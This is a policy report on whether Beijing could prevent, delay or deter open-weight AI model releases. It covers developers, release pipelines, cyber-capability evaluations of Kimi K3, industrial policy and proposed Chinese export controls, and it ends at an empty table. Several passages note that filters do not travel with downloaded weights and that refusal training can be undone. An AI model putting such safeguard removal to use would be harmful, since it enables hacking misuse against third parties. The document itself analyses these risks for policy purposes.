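# Limits on the Chinese state's ability to stop open-weight AI releases

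## Open-weight releases and the Chinese bodies that could stop one

Chinese companies publish some of the world's strongest AI models as files that anyone can download. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention to this practice in January 2025 with a model named R1, and several Chinese rivals do the same. The Chinese government has so far encouraged them. But the models have become good enough at hacking that analysts now ask whether Beijing will one day want to hold one back. Whether it could do so depends on what a company publishes, who handles the files before they reach the public, and which officials have authority over each step.

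### Weights, checkpoints and API access

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training is a long computation that adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The weights then determine the model's output for a given input. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint file and enough hardware can run the model.

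In an open-weight release, the developer puts a model's weights online for download. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe openness as a gradient, from models that never leave the company to models that anyone may download, use and modify. Many people would reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers also share their training data and code, which few do. Chinese officials and companies often say "open source" when they mean open weights.

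The alternative to an open-weight release is API access, where the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models only this way. A provider that keeps the weights can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. An open release permanently removes these abilities, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. This matters most to a state that wants to keep control of a model, because a company can shut off an API on an official's order but cannot disable copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

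### The main developers

Meinhardt and colleagues found in December 2025 that more than a dozen Chinese organisations, including startups, university laboratories and large technology companies, release capable models openly. Five of these organisations matter most for this section.

| Developer | Home city | Newest models, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | V4.1-Flash-1017, open since October |
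| Alibaba (the Qwen models) | Hangzhou | Qwen4-35B-A3B, open since early December |
| Moonshot AI (the Kimi models) | Beijing | Kimi K3, open since July; a successor, K3.1, is out |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (the GLM models) | Beijing | GLM-5.2, open since June; GLM-5.4 out in November, weights to follow |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | M4, launched on 3 December, weights to follow |

Chinese developers are releasing models quickly. The release list of DeepSeek (2025) has five entries for new or updated models between April and October 2026. MiniMax (2026) says its M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, and 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported that the company plans to open the weights some weeks after launch. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 in June, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (2026). It has been more careful with GLM-5.4. Subscribers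 to its coding plan got the model on 23 November, but API customers must wait for a safety assessment, and Z.ai promises only to open the weights "responsibly", according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). There is less evidence on Kimi K3.1, which an investor news item, 中财网's *MiniMax M4引爆国产模型拐点 开源多模态加速商业化* (2026), names as the Chinese model to beat.

At any given time, one or two of these companies have a model that customers can already use but whose weights have not yet been released. Officials could intervene most easily during this period.

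### From training to use

Moonshot's Kimi K3 went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026, much of it in public.

During training, the first stage, the weights sit on machines that the developer owns or rents, and few people can reach them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model up to that point. It contains 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

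Someone in the company must then decide to publish. Little is known about how most Chinese developers do this, but on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek put out a summary of its own procedure. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns by comparing an unreleased model with those already on the market:

- L1 models are weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may release their weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
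- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the best closed ones. They need extra risk analysis, countermeasures and the approval of a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models. The committee may approve a release only on written evidence that the remaining risk lies well below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so one model can be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), staff must also test any model meant for download with the filters used on the company's website and API removed, because people who download the weights will run them without those filters. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management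 and the legal, security, policy and product teams, among others, with outside experts by invitation. It is a company body, and nothing in the published outline gives the state a seat or a veto. But it does create a point at which a release can be delayed, and a small group of named people an official could call. 刘 (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it is uncertain whether the rules will hold when they cost the company money.

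The developer then uploads the weights to a host, a platform that stores them for download. The largest is Hugging Face, an American company; Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. In its launch post of 16 July, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI offered the model through its apps and API and promised the full weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted. Hugging Face's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed 230 people waiting with less than two days to go.

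Moonshot released the weights on schedule, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that day that they came to 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of the 2.8 trillion weights at about four bits, or half a byte, each, which makes about 1.4 terabytes. The rest is scaling factors and parts kept at higher precision. A data centre would need very little of its storage to hold the files, though they are large for a home computer. Downloading them over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about three and a half hours.

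People start copying an open-weight model as soon as it is released. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that developers anywhere may use, copy, modify and redistribute K3. But a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Other Hugging Face users soon had copies of K3 in their own accounts, with the text of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card attached.

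The last stage is use, which hardware limits. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips, so nearly all individuals are unable to run the full model, though companies can. By the evening of the release, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot had reason to welcome the help, since three days after launch it had stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. With other companies running K3, an order to Moonshot to shut down its servers would no longer have taken the model off the market.

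Users need inference code as well as weights to run a model. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) explains that how fast and cheaply the model runs depends on this code. DeepSeek open-sourced some of its inference code for Huawei's chips on 2 December. Withholding such code would make a published model more expensive to run but not unavailable, because outside programmers also write inference software.

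### Why officials might want to stop a release

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which it could do because Mythos is closed. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approach such capabilities, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and judge them too dangerous to release.

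Kimi K3 was an early test of how near that point is. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model before its weights were released and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at this work. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

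The other test simulated a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders and a deliberately planted attack path, and the model started with access to the inside, so the result shows a danger only to small, badly protected systems.

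UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. This finding probably matters less than the scores, because K3 is an open-weight model. Better safeguards would have protected its API but done little to prevent misuse of the downloaded weights. Filters on a company's servers do not come with the download, and anyone who holds the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

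Officials may worry less about K3 itself than about how quickly open-weight models are catching up. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. At that lag, counting from April 2026, open-weight models would have reached Mythos-level skill between August and November. K3 was well short of that level in July, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos's.

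Chinese officials may not fear the same things as their British or American counterparts. Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, doubts that they worry much about dissidents using open models, since surveillance and identity checks already cover the platforms where a dissident could reach many people, and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a much more plausible trigger for a crackdown (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). A model published in China is also available to people who would attack a Chinese bank or power company.

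### The bodies with a say

No single office in Beijing has the job of approving open-weight releases. Several can reach one, each from its own side.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls, so it has the most obvious claim to authority over model weights that foreigners will download. Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that in October 2026 MOFCOM proposed controls that would cover frontier models, with automatic approval for open-source technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public AI services. A developer must complete a filing with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, but the filing concerns the service, and a company can upload weights to a foreign host without offering any service in China.

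Three other central bodies work mainly through plans, money and standards: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning ministry). Their goodwill is valuable to a company short of chips and capital. The Ministry of State Security deals with espionage and state secrets, and the Ministry of Public Security deals with cybercrime. Either can turn a release into a security case.

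Provinces and cities supply developers with offices, subsidies and sometimes investment, and they like to publicize the results. The Beijing Municipal Government announced K3 under the title *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, presenting the model as an achievement of the city. A local government that promotes one release is unlikely to block the next on its own initiative.

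Central government agencies reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

### Four meanings of "stop"

People who say that Beijing could "stop" a release may have any of four things in mind, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

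To prevent a release, officials must learn of the plan in time and have enough power over the company to keep the weights from leaving it. To keep a capability out of circulation, and not just one model's weights, they need the same power over every other developer that is close to matching it.

Delaying a release past the date the developer wants is a smaller demand than stopping it, but it can achieve a good deal because a few months give defenders time to repair their systems. A delay also hurts the developer, whose model may no longer be the best when it comes out.

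A recall is an attempt to withdraw weights after publication. Even if the developer complied, the state would still have to remove every hosted and private copy worldwide.

Deterring a release means leaving it legal but making the developer afraid enough of the consequences to hold back. Deterrence is the hardest method to see from outside. Z.ai's caution over GLM-5.4 could come from fear of regulators, real concern about misuse, or a wish to sell API access without competitors for a while, and the public statement would read the same in each case.

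Beijing's willingness to stop a release is different from its ability to stop one. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping endorsed openness but also asked for security and control. Webster writes that the government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise. From this he infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The inference depends on the government having that ability and on officials having known about each model in time. It looks sound for K3, since Moonshot publicly announced the release date eleven days ahead. But a release that nobody tried to stop is evidence only about willingness, and doesn't show whether an attempt would have succeeded.

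## Why national industrial policy favours open releases

China's leaders have written open-source AI into their main economic plans, so an official who stopped an open release would be working against those plans. The plans are much of the reason Beijing has been willing to allow open releases of strong models, though they bind officials less than they might seem to.

### What the state has committed itself to

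The fullest commitment to open source is in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued this policy in August 2025 to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy. In it, the government promises to support open-source communities, reward contributors and cultivate projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. An item on foreign relations describes AI as an "international public good" and commits China to making the technology open-source and accessible.

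Both items promise support but do not oblige companies to publish their weights. The numerical targets are for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, which are to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

China's legislature approved the current five-year plan in March 2026, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The plan mentions open source only briefly. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, the section on the digital economy has one sentence on open source, about strengthening the "ecosystem" and the mechanisms behind it. A list of AI projects adds "globally open-source technology systems" as an aim of international cooperation. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country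 whose developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models. Premier Li Qiang did emphasise open source in March's annual government work report, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

The strongest endorsement came from Xi Jinping, who opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 AI plan, which predates large language models and used the phrase to mean shared software and research in general. Listeners in 2026 would have taken it to include open weights, though Xi did not mention them. He then said that AI must be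 "secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep it so.

An agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was also signed at the conference (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Cheung and Wang (2026) compare it to the development bank that China founded a decade earlier, but with access to models instead of loans. Xi's actual pledges to developing countries were more modest, and China could keep all of them without publishing another frontier model. He promised 5,000 training places, a set of regional cooperation centres, and a weather-warning system for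 30 countries.

### Making a short supply of chips go further

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of the best AI chips. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. China also spends far less on AI, though estimates vary. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the USCC, Luong (2026) puts AI investment in 2025 at $350 billion or more for four American companies and under $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, but notes a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China.

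A developer needs chips to train its next model and to run its current one for customers. Once it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for some customers on their own hardware, as they did for Moonshot after K3's release. A provider in America or Europe can run K3 on chips that US export controls keep out of China, because the controls restrict where chips go, not whose models foreign companies run on them.

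Open release also gives developers free engineering work from outsiders, who find ways to run a model faster or adapt it to new tasks. It lets Chinese developers learn from each other's work too. Luong cites DeepSeek's R1, which helped popularise the now-standard techniques of activating only part of a large model at a time and having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A company that can copy a working method doesn't have to use scarce chips to find it.

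Openness helps a developer serve its customers but does much less to help it build its next model, because it doesn't provide chips for training. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

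Open releases also help China's own chipmakers. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, so a rival chip needs new code before it can run a given model well. Engineers at Huawei or a smaller chipmaker have to write that code, then run the model to check its output. When the weights are public, they can start at once, without a private deal with the developer. Every chipmaker can also tune its product to the same few popular models, which lets customers compare chips on the same task.

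Liang says domestic products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage. But it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and Chinese factories can't make enough of them. The USCC noted in April that Chinese leaders have pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware anyway. The five-year plan also calls for joint work across "model–chip–cloud–application".

### Getting AI into Chinese industry

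The AI Plus targets require millions of businesses to start using AI, but Luong observes that Chinese customers are less willing than others to pay for software. Open models are cheap partly because several companies can sell access to the same model. In January 2026, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on a widely used index of ability.

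Some users care about control as much as price. A bank, a ministry or an army unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on its own machines and adapt it to secret data. Using a foreign closed model would mean sending that data abroad. A Chinese closed model would keep it in the country, but the provider could still cut off the service. Cheung and Wang therefore argue that open weights serve Beijing's idea of national security, which includes independence from suppliers. If they are right, security officials have reasons to support open releases, despite also having reasons to fear them.

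Luong sees a further gain in data. As cheap models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, these produce data about real work, which helps to train better models. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a related Chinese policy translated by CSET, includes a similar goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem in industry. The argument has a gap, because the developer of a downloaded model cannot see how it is used unless the user shares that information. Luong points out that Chinese companies can now record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect it but not necessarily to share it.

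Much of the domestic case for openness, including the benefits to chipmakers and to Chinese industry, doesn't strictly require a worldwide release. If weights circulated only inside China, Huawei could still tune its chips to them and factories could still run them. But a rule keeping the weights in China would be fragile, since thousands of companies would hold copies and a single leak would defeat it.

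### Winning users abroad

A model must be released worldwide to win foreign users. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that the company has to be open to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API". Customers who would never send their data to a server in Beijing may be happy to run a Beijing company's model on their own servers. Li also said that R1 changed minds at Z.ai, whose flagship model had been closed in 2024, by showing that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from it.

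Open releases can give the Chinese state influence abroad. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen. The law professor Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, where the cheap product creates demand for everything that goes with it. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, add two more motives, prestige and reducing the revenue of American companies.

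The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a phone network needs its supplier for parts and repairs, whereas a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it without Alibaba's approval. The company depends on Alibaba only for new versions. China therefore has some influence over foreign users as long as it keeps releasing models, and it would lose much of that influence by stopping.

### How much people use Chinese models

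The available figures all show Chinese models doing well, but they count different things. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite RAND and MIT Technology Review. Chatham House, citing the South China Morning Post, puts total downloads of the Qwen models at nearly one billion.

Download totals count requests for a file, so they are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One company's automated tests may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a cloud provider may fetch it once and serve a million people. Small models that run on a laptop are also much easier to download and try than a model the size of K3, so the totals are poor evidence about the use of China's strongest models. They also exclude closed models, which can't be downloaded.

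Derivatives, the modified versions that users make and share, are harder to inflate because each one takes some work to produce. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family there. Still, many may be experiments that nobody uses, and the count favours a family that has been around for years and comes in many sizes.

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, offers the closest thing to a measure of actual use. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. These figures exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or who run downloaded weights on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, which favours cheap ones. The ranking predates K3 and the autumn's American models, so it may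 well have changed. It seems safe to conclude that Chinese models lead among open models and are very popular with price-conscious developers, but their share of all AI use worldwide could still be small.

### What a halt would cost

The bill would depend on what officials stopped, and it would fall unevenly.

Startups such as Moonshot would probably suffer most if the state stopped open releases. They would have to serve all their customers with their own scarce chips, and they would lose publicity that helps them attract investors and staff. They would also lose a new source of income, a share of the revenue that outside providers earn from their models. Webster reports that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking such a share with Qwen 3.8. But a startup could charge more for its model if it were the only seller.

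Alibaba could cope more easily with a halt to open releases because it owns a large cloud business. Earlier in 2026 it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then returned to open weights for its top models. Webster thinks the decision to keep that version closed was commercial. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) described closing the best models as a way for Alibaba to escape a price war. ByteDance, which has always kept its models closed, would lose nothing directly and might gain customers.

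Foreign users would keep every model they had already downloaded, so a halt would have little immediate effect on them. At Moonshot's usual pace, a company that had built its product on K3 would miss one new generation after about six months and two after a year. It could buy API access instead, which Chinese officials have reportedly said their proposed export controls would not cover. But a hospital or government office that can't send its data to China would have to use another open model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, or pay for a closed American one.

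In October 2026, Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times) that a halt to open releases could be even more devastating for foreign startups and research institutions than for the Chinese AI industry. That could be true of a long halt, but a delay of a few months to one model would only inconvenience most of those startups and institutions.

Limiting foreign downloads would hurt the Chinese state's reputation. Chatham House expects such limits to make Chinese models less appealing, and Beijing's proposals on AI governance carry weight in large part because of those models. American companies would clearly benefit, since they would no longer face their cheapest competitors.

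Officials could avoid most of these drawbacks by restricting only the strongest models. Few users have the hardware for a model the size of K3, so a factory in Shenzhen or a university in Nairobi is more likely to run something smaller. The models that pose the greatest hacking risk are also the ones the fewest people can run themselves. Beijing would lose some prestige by holding one back, because the largest models get the most press coverage, but most of the world's users would keep the models they have.

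### Whether the policy binds officials

The Chinese government has often praised openness and has gained much from it, which makes a general ban on open releases harder to impose. Such a ban would hurt chipmakers, startups and diplomats, and it would conflict with the AI Plus initiative, which the planning ministry coordinates. Officials who wanted a ban would have to persuade others in the government.

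The case is much weaker for a single model, because officials could cite the same documents that promote openness to justify limiting or blocking its release. The AI Plus policy calls for "categorized and graded management" of AI, meaning stricter rules for riskier systems. The five-year plan adds security assessments and risk management over a system's whole life. Webster connects Xi's speech to Xi's 2014 formula that development and security depend on each other, and notes that China's main regulation on generative AI gives the two equal emphasis.

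The state could also restrict frontier weights and still keep its promise to support open source, because the term is loose enough to cover small models, datasets and software for Chinese chips. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded in 2025 that government support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open models, and warned that it was not guaranteed to continue.

### What analysts expect Beijing to do

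Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and expects it to step in only when a risk that nobody can reduce by other means outweighs the benefits. On this view, a high score on a hacking test would not be enough to make it intervene. A skilled team with Anthropic's computing power used Mythos to find serious flaws, and an attacker would need similar skill and computing power to make full use of an open model. For biological weapons, officials could tell developers to keep dangerous material out of the training data and still allow the release.

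Webster also suggests that Beijing may feel it has time. The best Chinese open models trail the best American ones by about six months, so any new kind of danger should appear in America first, and officials in Beijing could then block Chinese models about to reach the same level. This is plausible, but American companies would have to notice the danger and make it public, and Chinese officials would have to act before a comparable Chinese model was released. UK AISI estimates that the lag in hacking capabilities is four to seven months and shrinking, which leaves little time to do this.

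Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing is converging on a tiered system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive ones stay in China. When they wrote in August, their evidence was mostly that legal scholars had proposed such schemes, one of them at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, and that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV had explained the idea to the public in July. "Converging" was a strong word for that, and they acknowledge that the idea had not reached legislation. MOFCOM's October proposal to put frontier models under export control makes their reading more plausible. But the proposal includes automatic approval for open-source technology, so the tier that would keep some models in China is still missing.

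Others put more weight on the models' growing abilities. The researchers Shen interviewed in July described a government caught between security risks and its innovation strategy, and some warned that a regulatory response could be coming. One of them, Mark Witzke, pointed to biological as well as cyber risks. Fedasiuk (2026) went further in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, judging that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took a middle position in DigiChina's forum on the July speech, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Schaefer read the speech as a sign that China isn't ready to abandon open source, but expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

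Thorbecke argued in October that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models now but "is making clear that it can". That week's events fit this reading well. Days after the export proposal, a CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. The announcement reassured foreign users that the models would keep coming, but it also showed them and every Chinese developer that open releases were now to be registered with the state.

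None of these analysts expects Beijing to end open releases altogether, and most think it might limit the strongest models. They disagree more about when officials might act and what would prompt them to.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the same forum as Schaefer, asked whether the talk of restrictions comes from concern about dangerous AI or from fear that Chinese know-how will leak to competitors. The answer is unclear, and it may matter more than timing. Officials who feared misuse would want to keep a dangerous model's weights from everyone, including people in China. If they feared leaks, they would mainly want to keep foreigners out, and might worry less about weights than about the technical reports and training methods that developers publish with them. A model that is good at hacking but built by well-known methods would alarm only officials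 who feared misuse.

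## What Chinese law lets officials refuse

China controls technology exports mainly through the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain. In October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding large AI models to it. A developer would then need a licence before publishing the weights of its strongest model, but the ministries promised to grant these licences almost automatically.

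### How the export catalogue works

According to *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, Chinese law sorts technology exports into three categories. Nobody may export prohibited technology, and a company needs approval from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to export restricted technology. It can export any other technology without approval, but must register the contract with the ministry after signing it.

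Regulations from 2002 define export broadly to cover selling or licensing patents, passing on technical secrets, providing technical services, and any other transfer out of mainland China through trade, investment or cooperation. An open-weight release fits this definition awkwardly because it has no buyer, price or contract. A developer might argue that putting a file on a public website isn't an export. MOFCOM evidently thinks it is, since it has offered developers a simplified export licence for doing so.

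Export law covers only transfers abroad. A developer that gave its weights to every company in China and to nobody else would not need an export licence, so officials who feared misuse inside China would need some other law. But most real releases are posted on the open internet, where foreigners can download them too, and this lets MOFCOM claim authority over them.

The criteria for listing a technology give officials wide discretion. In the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), translated into English by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the grounds for prohibiting an export are the same as those for restricting one, beginning with national security, the public interest and public morality. So the criteria would not stop officials from moving a restricted technology to the prohibited list. The catalogue has covered technologies as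 different as battery materials and, until officials removed them in July 2025, traditional Chinese building techniques.

The ministries can also change the catalogue quickly. The July 2025 revision took effect on the day they published it (IP March, *China Revised Catalogue Of Technologies Prohibited Or Restricted From Export Again*, 2025).

### TikTok and the first controls on AI

MOFCOM first used the catalogue on AI in August 2020. President Trump had ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to take effect in 45 days, and ByteDance was under pressure to sell TikTok's American business. Three weeks after the order, MOFCOM restricted two AI technologies. One was "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", which describes the kind of algorithm that picks each user's next video. The other was interactive AI interfaces.

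ByteDance could still sell the app, but it now needed MOFCOM's permission to include the algorithm, probably the most valuable part of TikTok. President Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021, so the episode is poor evidence of how firmly Beijing would have held to a refusal. It is better evidence of how quickly MOFCOM can act, because the ministry imposed a licence requirement on one company's deal within three weeks, without naming the company.

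Three weeks might be enough time for officials to stop the release of a model like MiniMax's M4, whose weights are due some weeks after its launch. It would not have been enough for Kimi K3 unless officials had started work before Moonshot announced it.

In December 2022, the ministries proposed loosening the controls in a draft that narrowed the interface item to Chinese and minority languages. A Chinese-language chatbot could arguably still count as such an interface, but officials let DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish their models. Either they read the item more narrowly or they chose not to enforce it.

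### The talks of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, MOFCOM was considering controls meant for large models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, described a month of meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. MOFCOM led the meetings, and planning ministry officials attended. People familiar with the talks said participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, including some unreleased ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect.

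One of these people said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. A company that publishes its own weights is not leaking them, but an employee who uploaded them after officials had refused a release could face a far more serious charge than a breach of trade rules.

The Financial Times reported on 21 July that the consultations were continuing. Officials were asking how to limit technology transfers overseas, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) listed training data and chip designs among the subjects of the consultations.

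Reuters could not determine how the limits would work. It looked for hints in a tiered scheme from a separate discussion, the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Cheung and Wang attribute the scheme to Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University. The lowest tier would need only a filing, the middle tier would face export controls and a security assessment, and the top tier would normally stay closed.

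Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find software vulnerabilities or make parts of a chemical or biological weapon. The ban would apply within China as well as abroad, which an export rule cannot do. Neither scholar's proposal is law, but both are useful for judging how far MOFCOM's own proposal went.

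### What the October draft would control

On 16 October, the two ministries published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), usually called Announcement 48. They proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to a spokesperson's answers in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

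The public could comment on the October draft until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October, so the details could still change. After the draft of December 2022, the next full catalogue took a year to come out. Under one part that already applies, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with MOFCOM beforehand, though registration is not a licence.

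Annex 1 of the announcement contains the list itself. Token Runner, which read it item by item, found that a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "globally leading" level, which a note in the annex defines as the top ten worldwide on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

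The ministries would also restrict advanced AI agents, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The thresholds for agents are the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps, run 60 agents at once and use 200 tools.

The prohibited items are narrower. One is large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Core data is the most sensitive class in China's Data Security Law and includes data related to national security. Another is high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, as Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reported. A third is technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. These would apparently be the first AI technologies on the prohibited list, since Clifford Chance found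 none there when it wrote its guide and the July 2025 revision added none.

A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) summed up the draft as prohibiting "core" large models and restricting "important" ones, which resembles the upper two of Chen's tiers. But the draft prohibits only models trained on certain data, so a general-purpose model would not be prohibited just for being powerful. The draft also replaces Chen's security assessment with automatic licensing when a developer open-sources a restricted model.

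### Which routes abroad need a licence

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Offering a model abroad over the internet doesn't count, because the weights stay in China. The table shows how the draft would treat the main routes.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
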